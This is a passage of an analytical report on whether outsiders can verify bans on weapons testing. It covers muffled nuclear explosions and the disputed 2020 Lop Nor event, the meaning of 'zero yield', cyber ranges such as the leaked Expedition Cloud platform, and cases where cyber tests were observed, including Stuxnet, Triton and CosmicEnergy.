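For the salt cavity, dividing 1 kiloton by 70 gives 0.0143 kilotons. The logarithm of 0.0143 is -1.85, so the magnitude is 4.45 - 0.75 × 1.85, or about 3.1. The waves are about 24 times smaller than they would be without the cavity. These magnitudes are rough because the formula comes from much larger explosions in contact with rock, but all those for muffled explosions are well below 4.2, the magnitude that corresponds to Floyd's limit.

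Decoupling is difficult in practice. A cavity for a 1-kiloton explosion has to be tens of meters across, and a larger explosion needs a larger cavity. Digging one means removing tens of thousands of cubic meters of rock, which satellites might detect. The explosion also vaporizes rock, and Kitov warns that the gas may seep to the surface through cracks and reveal a test that seismometers missed. Thick salt deposits trap gas better and muffle seismic waves more, but only some regions have them.

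The tester also cannot be sure how well the cavity will work, an uncertainty the National Academies called "a difficult technical challenge". The yield is uncertain too. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, recall that the designers of the American Castle Bravo test of 1954 expected 6 megatons and got 15. A hidden test that exceeded its expected yield in the same way could be detected.

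How much this gap matters depends partly on what a state could learn from tests within it. The 2012 report, as Liang summarizes it, found that explosions below 100 tons could help with safety and simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 tons and 1 kiloton could help a state improve its designs and prove some untested ones. A government that considers verification adequate if it catches militarily significant cheating can tolerate some doubt about the smallest tests, but tests of several hundred tons are harder to dismiss.

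### The dispute over Lop Nor

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had set off a nuclear explosion on June 22, 2020, and had used decoupling to conceal it. In his *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control* (2026), he also accused China of preparing for tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons". According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the test ban treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) argues that all signatories, including China, are legally bound not to test even before the treaty takes effect.

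DiNanno gave no seismic data. The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test. On February 17, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, that a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nor, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from the test site. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes Yeaw as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion".

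China's ten documented tests at Lop Nor between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), a university-hosted group in California. The seismic waves from the 2020 event were less than a hundredth the size of those from the weakest of these tests.

Once Yeaw had given the time, 9:18 UTC, Floyd (2026) announced that the CTBTO's network had registered two very small events, 12 seconds apart, but that nobody could confidently assess their cause "with this data alone". Yeaw had described a single explosion, but the coordinates Floyd gave for the two events are about 60 kilometers apart.

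NORSAR, the Norwegian institute, also found a small signal at 9:18. The signal's P waves were strong compared with its S waves, as in an explosion. NORSAR pointed out that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them. It could not determine the location precisely, and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

Larger seismic events are easier to identify. In February 2022 a magnitude 4.8 event occurred close to Lop Nor. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared its waves with older recordings and found that they resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past nuclear tests. The smaller 2020 event produced far less data for such a comparison.

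If the event was an explosion and not an earthquake, its yield is also unclear. Ben Dando, who heads NORSAR's seismology and verification work, told Brumfiel that a nuclear explosion of magnitude 2.75 would be equivalent to perhaps tens of tons of TNT. The hard-rock formula gives about 5 tons and the Nevada formula about 36. Dando estimated that if China set off the explosion in a cavity, the yield could have been hundreds of tons or even a kiloton.

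This estimate depends on the site's geology, which commentators disagree about. Rodgers and Bermudez thought Lop Nor suitable for decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. Liang notes that China's past tests there were in granite and other rock, where the muffling would be weaker. The rock around the tunnels matters more than the salt on the lake bed, so the factor of 20 to 40 seems more relevant unless China has dug into thick salt somewhere else.

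Satellite images were also inconclusive. Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of Lop Nor's northern tunnels from March 26 and June 25, 2020, and saw no significant change. They cautioned that the site is large and that a test might leave no mark visible from above. The US Geological Survey listed a magnitude 4.1 event on the day of the alleged test, but it was about 200 kilometers away and more than an hour later.

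China called the accusation "completely groundless" on February 11 and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own testing. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) reported in *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation by February 17. In *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) also judged the seismic evidence inconclusive.

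The American government may have better evidence that it has not published. When Brumfiel asked, Yeaw declined to say whether the government had any intelligence beyond the seismic readings. The public evidence fits a small nuclear test, a chemical explosion or an earthquake. Inspectors might have ruled out some of these in 2020 if the treaty had been in force.

### The September 2026 experiment in Nevada

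The United States has since worked on detecting muffled, or decoupled, explosions. On September 30, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons program, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada National Security Site, where the country once tested its bombs. NNSA (2026) said the experiment focused especially on decoupled explosions and linked it directly to the accusation against China. It compared decoupling to the way a stealth aircraft looks smaller on radar.

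The researchers used seismometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, weather instruments and air samplers. They also put traceable radioactive substances, called radiotracers, in the tunnel. A cavity weakens seismic waves but does not necessarily stop gas from escaping, so knowing how gas moves through rock could help detect tests that seismometers miss. NNSA plans to use the data to check its computer models and improve its detection software, but has not announced a new detection limit. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* (2026) reported the announcement and repeated China's earlier denial.

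Experiments like this can themselves raise suspicion abroad, because from a distance a chemical explosion at an old nuclear test site looks much like a small nuclear one. *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield* (2026) examines neutrino detection as a possible remedy. A nuclear explosion releases an intense burst of neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. A detector outside the tunnel could therefore help a host show that no nuclear explosion had taken place, without giving visitors access to the experiment.

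### What "zero yield" means

The treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define a nuclear explosion. During the negotiations, some states wanted to ban every explosive experiment that involved fission. American negotiators objected that any lump of plutonium produces a little fission energy even at rest. They proposed to ban only experiments with a self-sustaining chain reaction, and other nuclear powers have largely followed this interpretation, as de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues explain.

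In a chain reaction, neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. Physicists describe it with a simple equation:

dN/dt = α × N

α is the rate at which the number of neutrons grows. If α is negative, the reaction dies away and the experiment is subcritical. If it is positive, the number of neutrons grows exponentially and the experiment is supercritical. In this kind of experiment, α rises as chemical explosives compress the plutonium, then falls as the plutonium expands. Under the American reading, the experiment is legal only if α stays below zero throughout.

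This makes "zero yield" a misleading name, because a legal experiment can still release some fission energy. Outsiders also cannot observe whether an experiment crossed the limit. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues found that gamma rays from the debris depend on the total yield and do not directly show whether α was ever positive.

Specialists disagree about how firm the common understanding is. A group of eminent persons convened by the CTBTO insisted that all signatories share the zero-yield understanding (CTBTO, 2019). Rodgers and Bermudez consider the lack of an agreed definition a serious gap and want the five long-established nuclear powers to negotiate a definition. Both can be right, since governments may agree on the principle without having written down where subcritical testing ends.

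A state can also exceed a testing limit by mistake. Rodgers and Bermudez cite Coulomb-C, an American safety test in December 1957 that unexpectedly yielded 500 tons and forced the evacuation of part of the test site. They list an accident among the possible explanations for the alleged Chinese test.

The ambiguity has political effects. On October 30, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. DiNanno later said that the president meant Russian and Chinese tests that produce a nuclear yield. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, by contrast, called the planned tests "noncritical explosions" in an interview (Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing*, 2025). In May 2026, Wright said that the country did not need explosive testing but acknowledged that the president could order it anyway (Salem, 2026).

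Inspectors could check for some of these tests if the host country let them in. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues simulated 66 million combinations of experiments and measurements and trained a computer model to estimate the yield from gamma rays. With a limit of 1 kilogram of TNT, the model could tell whether a yield was over or under the limit more than 95 percent of the time, even when the difference was only 100 grams. Its yield estimates were off by 12.4 percent on average. The method worked for measurements taken between a month and a year after an experiment.

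These results come from simulations in which the detector is 20 centimeters from the steel vessel that contains the debris. No one could make this measurement from abroad. The method also measures yield, so it would suit a treaty that permits a small yield better than one that depends on the sign of α. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest permitting monitored tests below perhaps 500 tons if the United States insists on testing. That limit would match what the network can identify, but it would also allow some of the tests that the National Academies thought useful for improving weapons.

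### Weapons work without nuclear explosions

The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992, but its weapons program has continued, and now relies on subcritical experiments, other laboratory work and computer simulation. In a subcritical experiment, engineers use chemical explosives to shock a small amount of plutonium in a sealed vessel underground and measure how the metal behaves. One experiment in Nevada produced data on more than two hundred channels, according to NNSS.

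Engineers use such measurements in supercomputer calculations of how a whole warhead would perform. Data from old tests help them check whether the calculations are right. According to Exchange Monitor, American laboratories compare subcritical results with data from tests before 1992. The country has 1,054 tests to draw on, by Rodgers and Bermudez's count. A state without such records could run similar software but would have much less to check it against.

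This work covers both old and new parts. Lawrence Livermore recently exposed small samples from two warhead cores, one from the late 1980s and one newly made, to intense neutron radiation, ExecutiveGov reported. After a successful subcritical experiment in Nevada, Marvin Adams, a senior NNSA official, said there was "no technical need" to return to explosive tests. He also recalled the agency's June 2023 announcement that it would hold subcritical experiments more often.

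Nuclear explosions were once a good indication of how actively the United States was developing warheads. They no longer are, although the government has not hidden the change and issues press releases about its subcritical experiments. A visible stage of development can stop being useful to outsiders who want to track progress because developers no longer need it. The same could happen with large AI training runs if developers learn to get the same results with less computing.

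Other traces of weapons work are much harder for an outside observer to interpret than a large explosion. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Brumfiel that satellites have shown new equipment areas, more housing and at least one new tunnel at Lop Nor. China could use a tunnel for permitted subcritical experiments or for banned tests, and the entrance would look the same.

Explosive testing still has some value, however, because simulation has limits. Simulation depends on expensive facilities and experienced staff, and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that NNSA had not fully assessed what these would cost. It also works best for designs close to ones that a country has already tested. China is thought to have conducted only 45 tests, so its designers would probably learn more from another explosion than American designers would. Brumfiel, like Rodgers and Bermudez, reports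 the argument that the United States should not resume testing because its rivals would gain more if everyone did.

New nuclear states have the smallest archives of test data. A crude first bomb may not need a test, but smaller or more powerful designs seem to, and North Korea accepted the publicity and sanctions that came with six test explosions between 2006 and 2017. Monitoring for explosions is therefore most informative about countries that are still learning to build advanced weapons, though even then it may give warning only for a limited time. North Korea has announced no test since 2017, yet DiNanno described its nuclear program as still growing in size and sophistication.

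## Cyber weapon tests on closed ranges

A cyber weapon is software that a state uses to disrupt or damage another country's computers, or the machines those computers control. As with a warhead, its makers can't be sure it works until they have tested it. But they can test it indoors, on a copy of the network they want to attack, and sensors in other countries normally won't detect the test.

### What a state needs to learn

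Planners first want to know whether the weapon works on its particular target. A bomb damages almost any building, whereas some cyber weapons need tools and access specific to one system, as Borghard and Lonergan explained in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (2018). The target's owner may also repair the flaw that the weapon depends on, so both the weapon and its test results can quickly go out of date. General Paul Nakasone, who then led US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that a guided bomb might stay useful for 15 years but that his own tools "rarely last six months", according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon's weapon tester pushes for better assessments of offensive cyber tools* (2021).

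Planners also want to know whether the weapon will spread. Commanders can allow for the blast radius of a missile, but a program that copies itself may reach computers in countries outside the conflict. In fiscal 2018 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, worked with the military group that estimates the effects of munitions to identify the data needed to predict the effects of cyber weapons.

Testers also want to know whether defenders will notice the weapon. Cary (2022), in *Downrange*, a survey of Chinese cyber ranges, describes trials that check whether security software detects new malware (harmful software). The security software's maker can use the results to improve its product, and an attacker can use them to avoid detection. Cary reports that China's military has bought systems for such trials.

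A real attack would answer all of these questions, but it might also use up the weapon. Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace*, call a tool that exploits a publicly unknown flaw a "one-shot weapon", because using it reveals the flaw and the method of attack. A country can reuse a nuclear bomb's design after testing it publicly, but it may have to build a new cyber weapon after demonstrating one. Developers therefore have a strong reason to test cyber weapons in private, even though no treaty forbids public tests.

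### How a range works

Most cyber ranges consist of virtual machines, which are programs that behave like separate computers. One physical server can run many of them, so adding more costs little. Cary writes that the best government-funded ranges can simulate millions of connections. The operators choose each machine's operating system, connect the machines and add defenses to imitate a chosen network. A team then carries out its attack while the range records what happens. Afterward the operators can restore the network to its original state and let the team try again.

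Software copies are less reliable when the target is a physical system such as an electrical substation or a gas pipeline. Range operators therefore sometimes connect real industrial equipment to the simulated network to test the attack on the kind of device it would target in the field. Cary notes that few organizations pay to rebuild a specific network entirely with real hardware.

A range test is also limited by how much its operators know about the target. According to C4ISRNET, the Pentagon's testers asked for better access to intelligence on targets and their defenses. They also wanted more help from cyber experts, mock opponents who could imitate an advanced adversary, and ranges for attacks that travel by radio. In their annual report, they found that realistic testing was not routine or rigorous enough to give commanders confidence in the weapons.

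That finding suggests a state can acquire cyber weapons without testing them thoroughly. Cary thought rehearsal mattered most to teams that want to damage physical systems with precision. Similarly, advanced nuclear weapon designs need testing more than crude ones.

### The American and Chinese ranges

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the US National Cyber Range in 2008. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Pentagon organizations ran seven large experiments on it during a one-year trial. According to a Department of Defense budget document, the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Pentagon's test facilities, took over the range on October 1, 2012. The center's page *National Cyber Range* says the range could run four separate tests at once, at different classification levels up to Top Secret.

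The range has since grown into a complex of several sites, which a secure network connects to one another and to remote users. The center's public page, *National Cyber Range Complex*, says the sites are used for testing, training and mission rehearsal, with the aim of making American systems more resilient and improving "the effectiveness of our offensive capabilities".

The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, observed or supported more than ten test events for offensive cyber tools in fiscal 2018, and C4ISRNET reported seven for fiscal 2020. The seven ranged from small devices for use against terrorists to advanced attacks for use against states. These figures are minimums, because other tests may have taken place without the office. Outsiders know the figures only because the Pentagon chose to release them.

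China's first publicly acknowledged national range dates from 2010, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences set one up with universities in Beijing. By 2022, Cary found, 19 of China's 34 provinces had built ranges or were building them. The survey examined five facilities with ties to the military or the security services:

| Facility | What people do there | Military or security tie |
|---|---|---|
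| National Big Data Cyber Range, Guiyang | Attack and defense exercises, some with industrial equipment | The state agency for defense industry has praised it |
| Guangcheng City, Chengdu | A yearly contest for control of simulated power, transport and water systems | Military teams have competed |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | Research on AI, industrial systems and smart cars, with a supercomputer | Its partners include the military's National University of Defense Technology |
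| Zhejiang Lab, Zhejiang province | Research on attacking and defending industrial systems, and on finding software flaws with AI | The same university has a seat on an oversight committee |
| Space range of the state company CASIC | Practice at attacking and defending space systems | CASIC supplies satellites and missiles to the military |

Much of this information comes from Chinese state media, government websites and job advertisements. *Simulation Meets Reality* (Danowski, 2025) uses similar material to identify 120 Chinese companies that offer ranges or live attack-and-defense exercises. Between late 2024 and early 2025, the US government sanctioned or indicted three firms that sell such services, alleging links to hackers who targeted American systems.

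One of the three, Integrity Tech, is also the leading builder of ranges that imitate Chinese cities. In October 2026, agencies from the United States and six allied countries warned that the company was enabling hackers who steal data from organizations worldwide, according to the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026). Research of this kind can show who owns ranges and whom they work with, but rarely what anyone tested on a given day.

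### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Dimona

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. It attacked the centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium. One part of the worm made the centrifuges spin out of control. Another part recorded readings from normal operation and played them back to the plant's staff, so that nothing seemed wrong. Stuxnet appears to have destroyed about a fifth of Iran's centrifuges.

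In January 2011 the New York Times reported that Israel had tested the Stuxnet worm beforehand, and described the worm as a joint American and Israeli project. According to Globes' *NY Times*, an Israeli summary of the report, Israel's closed nuclear complex in the desert at Dimona was running centrifuges "virtually identical" to Iran's, and Israel had used them over the previous two years to test the worm's effectiveness. An unnamed American expert on nuclear intelligence said that testing the worm required knowing the machines, and that it had worked because "the Israelis tried it out".

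The evidence for this test is what anonymous intelligence and military experts told reporters. American and Israeli officials generally refused to discuss Dimona. Schneier (2011), in *More Stuxnet News*, called the revelations interesting but also linked to a rival theory that China had made the worm. A reader objected in the comments that the United States already had centrifuges of the same type, from a shipment bound for Libya, and didn't need Israel's. This objection casts more doubt on the test's location than on whether it happened, since Stuxnet was built for such specific equipment that its developers very probably practiced on real machines somewhere.

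If the report is right, this was a realistic weapons test that probably involved spinning real centrifuges until they broke. The published account is not based on any outside measurement. A building full of centrifuges would not look out of place at a nuclear complex, and centrifuges breaking indoors would not cause ground shaking that another country could detect. The worm began circulating around the world in mid-2009, and experts later took its code apart, but they learned about the weapon from its use rather than from the test. The public did not hear about the test until January 2011.

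The same report describes a second sign of preparation, which is even harder to interpret. In 2008 the German company Siemens worked with Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, to look for weaknesses in its industrial controllers, a kind that Iran used at its enrichment plants. Siemens said the work was part of a routine effort to protect its products, which may well be true. But the work also apparently gave the United States a chance to find the flaws that Stuxnet exploited a year later.

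### Expedition Cloud

Outsiders know far more about Expedition Cloud, a Chinese platform for rehearsing cyberattacks, than they otherwise would because files leaked from a developer's computer. The developer shared the computer with his wife, and it was heavily infected with malware that apparently copied files, including the couple's personal ones, to a server anyone could open. *Critical strike*, a post on the blog NetAskari, gave an early account of the platform's design. The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors' critical infrastructure* later reviewed the source code, training material and work reports.

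CyberPeace, a Chinese security company with extensive government and military links, developed the platform. According to NetAskari, the files go back to 2021 and include the client's requirements. The client wanted a system that could serve 300 users and a library of templates for building copies of important networks belonging to China's main opponents around the South China Sea and in Indochina. The Record lists power, energy transmission, transportation and smart homes among the sectors to copy.

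An exercise on Expedition Cloud has two stages. A reconnaissance group explores the copied network and reports what it finds. An attack group then uses the report to choose a way in and pursue the goal of the exercise. The platform logs the network traffic and every action and decision, so analysts can replay the whole operation and compare one team or method with another. The documents treat these logs as the main product of an exercise, ahead of any skill the participants gain.

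Dakota Cary, who wrote the 2022 survey, told The Record that such practice shortens the time attackers need inside a real network. They can break in once to map it, build a copy, rehearse, and return later already familiar with it. Allar Vallaots of CR14, an Estonian range that NATO uses for its Locked Shields exercise, pointed to the strict separation between the platform's internal and external parts. He said operators would build a range that way to protect classified tools, which suggested the platform was for rehearsal more than training.

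Independent experts were highly confident that the files were real because of their volume, variety and technical detail. They also saw no plausible customer other than the Chinese state, although Cary said they could see what had been built but not the purchase order.

It is less certain which part of the state ordered the platform. NetAskari named the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Its evidence included a contact list for one of the ministry's research departments, but the requirements came from photographs of an unsigned paper without a letterhead. The Record concluded that the documents do not identify the customer, and its experts thought CyberPeace might have sold the system to several agencies.

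The files also leave out the goals of particular missions and any custom hacking tools. They mention only "weapon images", which seem to be standard attacker workstations that each customer could equip as it liked. Because the leak came from a developer, not a user, it documents the platform's design much better than how it was used. The Record did not connect the platform to any real attack.

Both accounts describe a platform for offense. The Record found no role for defenders, but NetAskari reproduced a design overview that lists contests between attacking and defending teams, along with individual training and research on software flaws. The platform could apparently host some ordinary training, even though its purpose seems clear.

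### Why outsiders could not check a ban

Suppose governments agreed to ban tests of cyber weapons. The argument that nobody could verify such a ban from outside has four premises:

1. Developers can test a cyber weapon in isolation.
2. Isolation keeps any signal from reaching outsiders.
3. The building, its power use and its data traffic look like those of ordinary computing.
4. Defenders train on the same ranges.

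The American range runs several secret tests side by side, so isolated testing is possible. Making a test realistic is harder, because a good copy of a foreign network requires detailed knowledge of that network, and attackers may have to break in to get it. The victim can sometimes detect the break-in before the attack, when a warning would be most useful. But states routinely break into each other's networks for ordinary intelligence, so a victim who detects a break-in cannot conclude that anyone is building a copy. Some states have also tried weapons on live targets, where the victims had a chance to notice.

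Expedition Cloud was only partly closed off, so the claim that no signals get out needs more qualification. The blog NetAskari describes a protected internal network for storing tools and records, an external part with a relay server reachable over the public internet, and a plan for 200 further machines around the world, each with its own public address. The blog's check of addresses from the documents found some of the machines still running in China. A police bureau in Sichuan had once used one of the addresses for its website.

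An outsider could in principle have found parts of the platform by scanning the internet, but the scan would have shown a heavily firewalled server, and such servers are common. NetAskari knew which addresses mattered from the leaked files, and even then it could not tell whether the old police address still belonged to the system.

CyberPeace could have prevented the leak by keeping the files off a home computer, so the leak was not a signature in the way seismic waves are. A treaty cannot depend on such mistakes, although intelligence agencies benefit from them.

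Many ranges are in publicly known buildings. The Guiyang range occupies four buildings at No. 1 Data Security Road, and Cary's survey includes a photograph. In the United States, Eglin Air Force Base's *Test Resource Management Center National Cyber Range Complex Eglin Site* describes the facilities there and gives a telephone number. OODA Loop's *National Cyber Ranges* puts the range in Charleston, South Carolina, at 10,500 square feet. Planners and coordinators work in one half, and events take place in the other, which is a secure facility.

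Knowing the location of a cyber range helps outside observers much less than knowing the location of a nuclear test site. The location of Lop Nor is also public, but other countries can use seismometers to detect when something large explodes there. Users of the Guiyang range could switch from a student competition to a rehearsal for an attack without any measurable change outside it. Electricity use also reveals little, because virtual machines run on the same servers as other software. Peng Cheng Laboratory has a supercomputer that Cary estimated to be half as fast as the world's fastest at the time, and such a machine uses a great deal of power. It also trained a Chinese language model, so high power use would only show that the computer was busy.

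A state that wanted more secrecy could avoid its well-known ranges. Cary could not determine where the Chinese Academy of Sciences' 2010 range was or what became of it. A small range needs only a few servers, which would fit in almost any office.

The strongest evidence concerns the defensive use of ranges. The American complex serves both defense and offense by its own account, and teams at the Chinese competitions practice both. The work on Siemens controllers could help protect factories or sabotage them. Under a ban that still allowed defensive exercises, outsiders would have to tell whether a team was learning to stop an attack or preparing to carry it out, even though both involve attacking a simulated network.

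An inspector inside the range might be able to tell whether it was used to prepare attacks. A detailed copy of a foreign power company's network, or a library of such copies, would be hard to explain as training for defenders at home. But this evidence would consist of files, which can be deleted. Cary told The Record about a 2018 paper by the Chinese professor Li Jianhua, which recommended separating the parts of a range so that operators could completely destroy sensitive information. A cyber range can look unused much sooner than a nuclear test site, which can keep traces of a test for weeks.

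The argument therefore holds up well. Outsiders can often learn that a range exists, and sometimes who runs it, but they would need access to its computers to learn about the tests.

### Inspection and spying

Governments could in theory get that access by agreement, but Borghard and Lonergan thought this unrealistic. People can write malicious software almost anywhere, so a state would have to open all of its government networks to inspection. The inspectors would learn where those networks were vulnerable and could use this to attack them. A narrower agreement might cover only declared ranges, which would expose much less but leave a violator free to test somewhere else.

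The alternative is to spy on the other side's networks, as satellites once photographed missile sites. Borghard and Lonergan pointed out that a satellite observes passively from a distance, while a hacker has to enter the network. A government that finds foreign hackers in its systems can't easily tell whether they are verifying a treaty, gathering ordinary intelligence or preparing an attack, and it may respond as if it were under attack. Governments have promised in treaties not to interfere with each other's satellites, but they are unlikely to promise the same for hackers in their military networks.

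Reinhold and Reuter reached a similar view by reviewing the usual tools of arms control. They expect problems in cyberspace with any measure that limits the number of weapons, separates civilian from military use or defensive from offensive use, assigns responsibility for an action, or requires practical monitoring. A large part of the problem is that anyone can duplicate software without effort or loss. They list aerial images and seismic sensors among the ways to verify a treaty without visiting a site, but neither would detect a cyber test.

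They also point out that a treaty has to define what it bans before anyone can monitor compliance. Some definitions of a cyber weapon depend on the target, the purpose and the damage, which outsiders can assess after an attack but not during a test. Reinhold and Reuter prefer to classify software by measurable technical properties, a method they proposed in 2021. That could make a ban clearer, but an inspector would still need a copy of the software to measure.

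Both pairs of authors still recommend confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information and keeping lines of communication open in a crisis. Governments can take these steps even if they cannot check everything they are told. The Pentagon's published counts of offensive cyber tests are a modest example, since foreign governments learn something from them but cannot confirm the numbers.

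## Cyber tests that outsiders have seen

A cyber test stays hidden only if the testers keep it on their own range. In *Steps towards Monitoring Cyberarms Compliance*, four researchers from the US Naval Postgraduate School and the Air Force Research Institute doubted that they would (Rowe, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2011). They argued that secret tests are a poor guide to how a cyber weapon will perform, so a state that wants to rely on its weapon will try it on live targets, where other people may notice. They concluded that testing "will be seen before a serious attack".

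### Why a state might leave the range

A cyber weapon relies on flaws that the target's owner may repair. It also has to enter a remote system, control it and often spread to others, and a copy of the target may react differently from the original at any of these steps. Rowe and colleagues compared cyber weapons to complex new aircraft, which often perform badly at first. They thought that more secret tests are less realistic. *Challenges in Monitoring Cyberarms Compliance*, a journal version of their paper, says that cyber weapons need considerable testing, "preferably against live targets".

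The Pentagon's testers have made a similar complaint about realism, so that part of the argument is well supported. It is less clear that states will respond by testing on live targets. A state can instead build a better copy of the target, as Israel reportedly did with the centrifuges at Dimona and China planned to do with foreign networks on Expedition Cloud. It can also use a weapon it doesn't fully trust.

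Rowe and colleagues also expected states to make little effort to hide an attack, because an attack with a political purpose works better if the victim knows who is behind it. A test has no such purpose, and they expected states to test "unobtrusively", so tests may be harder to notice than attacks.

### Traffic, decoys and disks

Their monitoring plan starts with sensors where traffic enters a country's important networks. Governments would share at least the source, destination and size of each data packet the sensors record. This information is not very sensitive, and it remains useful when the packets' contents are encrypted.

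Analysts would then check whether the victims of hostile traffic have something political in common. Criminals mostly attack whoever they can, while a state chooses its targets. One measure that Rowe and colleagues suggested is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which expresses how far an observed distribution is from the expected one:

D = Σ p × log2(p / q)

For each country, p is its share of the victims this week and q is its usual share. D is zero when every country has its usual share. If a country normally has 2 percent of the world's victims and this week has 20 percent, and all other countries are treated as one group, D is 0.2 × log2(0.2 / 0.02) + 0.8 × log2(0.8 / 0.98), or about 0.43. A trial against a single power company might raise the country's share only from 2 to 2.1 percent, which gives a D of about 0.00004. Ordinary weekly variation would hide a change that small, so the method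 suits broad attacks much better than careful ones.

Decoys could catch some of what the statistics miss. A decoy is a website or network that defenders build to attract attackers and can monitor much more closely than a normal site. But it works only if the attackers choose it, and a team preparing to attack one kind of power station has little reason to practice on something else.

Rowe and colleagues also wanted inspectors to examine computers, for example in a country that had agreed to give up cyber weapons as part of a peace settlement. In the 1990s, UN inspectors in Iraq became suspicious of supposed food plants because they had airlocks. Similarly suspicious signs on a disk might be stolen source code, tools for disguising programs or a detailed map of a foreign network. The researchers had collected more than 2,000 disk images from around the world and were developing software to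 pick out unusual files quickly. They noted that specialists can often recover deleted files, which partly addresses the concern that a range's operators would erase the evidence.

Rowe and colleagues also proposed safeguards for the host country, such as areas closed to inspectors and devices that prevent inspectors from planting anything on a disk. These would reduce the risk of spying that worried Borghard and Lonergan, but a violator could hide the weapon in a closed area. Some of the clues are also ambiguous. Rowe and colleagues acknowledged that tools for testing code and for controlling other computers have legitimate uses, and a company that defends against known attacks is likely to have copies of them.

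### Estonia and Georgia

Rowe and colleagues gave the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, which preceded the 2008 attacks on Georgia, as an example of a live test. The example is weak because the attacks on Estonia had an obvious motive of their own. Park and Walstrom (2017), in *Cyberattack on Critical Infrastructure*, describe how Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the center of the capital in April 2007. Riots followed, and for three weeks pro-Russian hackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic, defaced them and sent masses of spam. This account explains the attacks without assuming a plan to attack Georgia a year later.

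An attack in July 2008 fits the argument better. Hackers flooded the website of Georgia's president, Mikheil Saakashvili, with traffic and took it down. *Russia behind Georgia cyberwar?* (Waterman, 2008) reported on July 25 that several American internet monitoring centers, including one run by the Department of Homeland Security, had watched the attack. Two weeks later, Russian tanks entered South Ossetia and Georgian government sites crashed. UNIAN's *Before the Gunfire, Cyberattacks* said the July attack "may have been a dress rehearsal", and the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, used the same phrase.

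So outsiders saw a possible test before the serious attack, as Rowe and colleagues predicted, but did not recognize it as one. Waterman, writing before the war, described it as the latest in a string of cyberattacks on neighbors at odds with Russia. The method was also simple and impossible to hide, since it works by sending a site more traffic than it can handle. Weapons that need the most testing, such as those aimed at industrial machinery, don't necessarily produce a flood of traffic.

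### The tools behind Triton

In 2017 hackers attacked a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with Triton, malware designed for industrial control systems. The American security company FireEye investigated and found several tools the attackers had used inside the plant's network. By comparing file hashes, which serve as digital fingerprints, it then discovered that a single user had run some of the same files in a malware-testing environment.

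FireEye's *TRITON Attribution* (2018) dates the user's activity there to at least 2013. The user kept changing some files so that fewer antivirus programs would recognize them. In 2017 the user retested a file from 2014, and the attackers used it in the plant's network less than a week later. When the attackers had trouble running a tool on the victim's machines, the user soon tested a customized version, and the attackers tried it the next day.

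The tests also helped FireEye identify who was behind them. One file contained the user name of a man in Moscow who, according to an old social media profile, had been a professor at the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, which the Russian government owns. Someone had used an internet address registered to the institute to scout the group's targets and follow news about Triton. FireEye concluded with high confidence that the institute had supported the intrusion.

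This is good evidence that testers can leave traces outside a closed range. The earliest traces appeared about four years before the attack, but FireEye could interpret them only because it could compare them with the attackers' tools from the plant. Until then, the traces showed only that one user was experimenting with malware. FireEye also had no specific evidence that the institute had built Triton itself. The tests FireEye described were of tools for getting into networks and moving around in them, many adapted from freely available software. It reported no tests of the part of the malware that affected the plant's equipment.

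### CosmicEnergy

In December 2021 someone in Russia uploaded a program for disrupting power grids to VirusTotal, Google's public service for scanning suspicious files. The security company Mandiant later found the program while searching for new threats, not because of an attack, according to TechRadar's *This dangerous Russian-linked malware could shut down power grids*. Mandiant named the program CosmicEnergy and published its findings in May 2023.

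According to The Record's *New Russia-linked malware can physically harm power grids, Mandiant reports*, a comment in CosmicEnergy's code mentioned "Solar Polygon", a project for training Russian cybersecurity specialists. "Polygon" is the Russian word for a proving ground. Rostelecom, the country's largest telecom company, organized the project, and its security branch, Rostelecom-Solar, had received a government subsidy in 2019 for training and exercises, SecurityWeek reported. Mandiant suggested that a contractor had written CosmicEnergy to simulate attacks in power-cut exercises, but it lacked the evidence to be sure.

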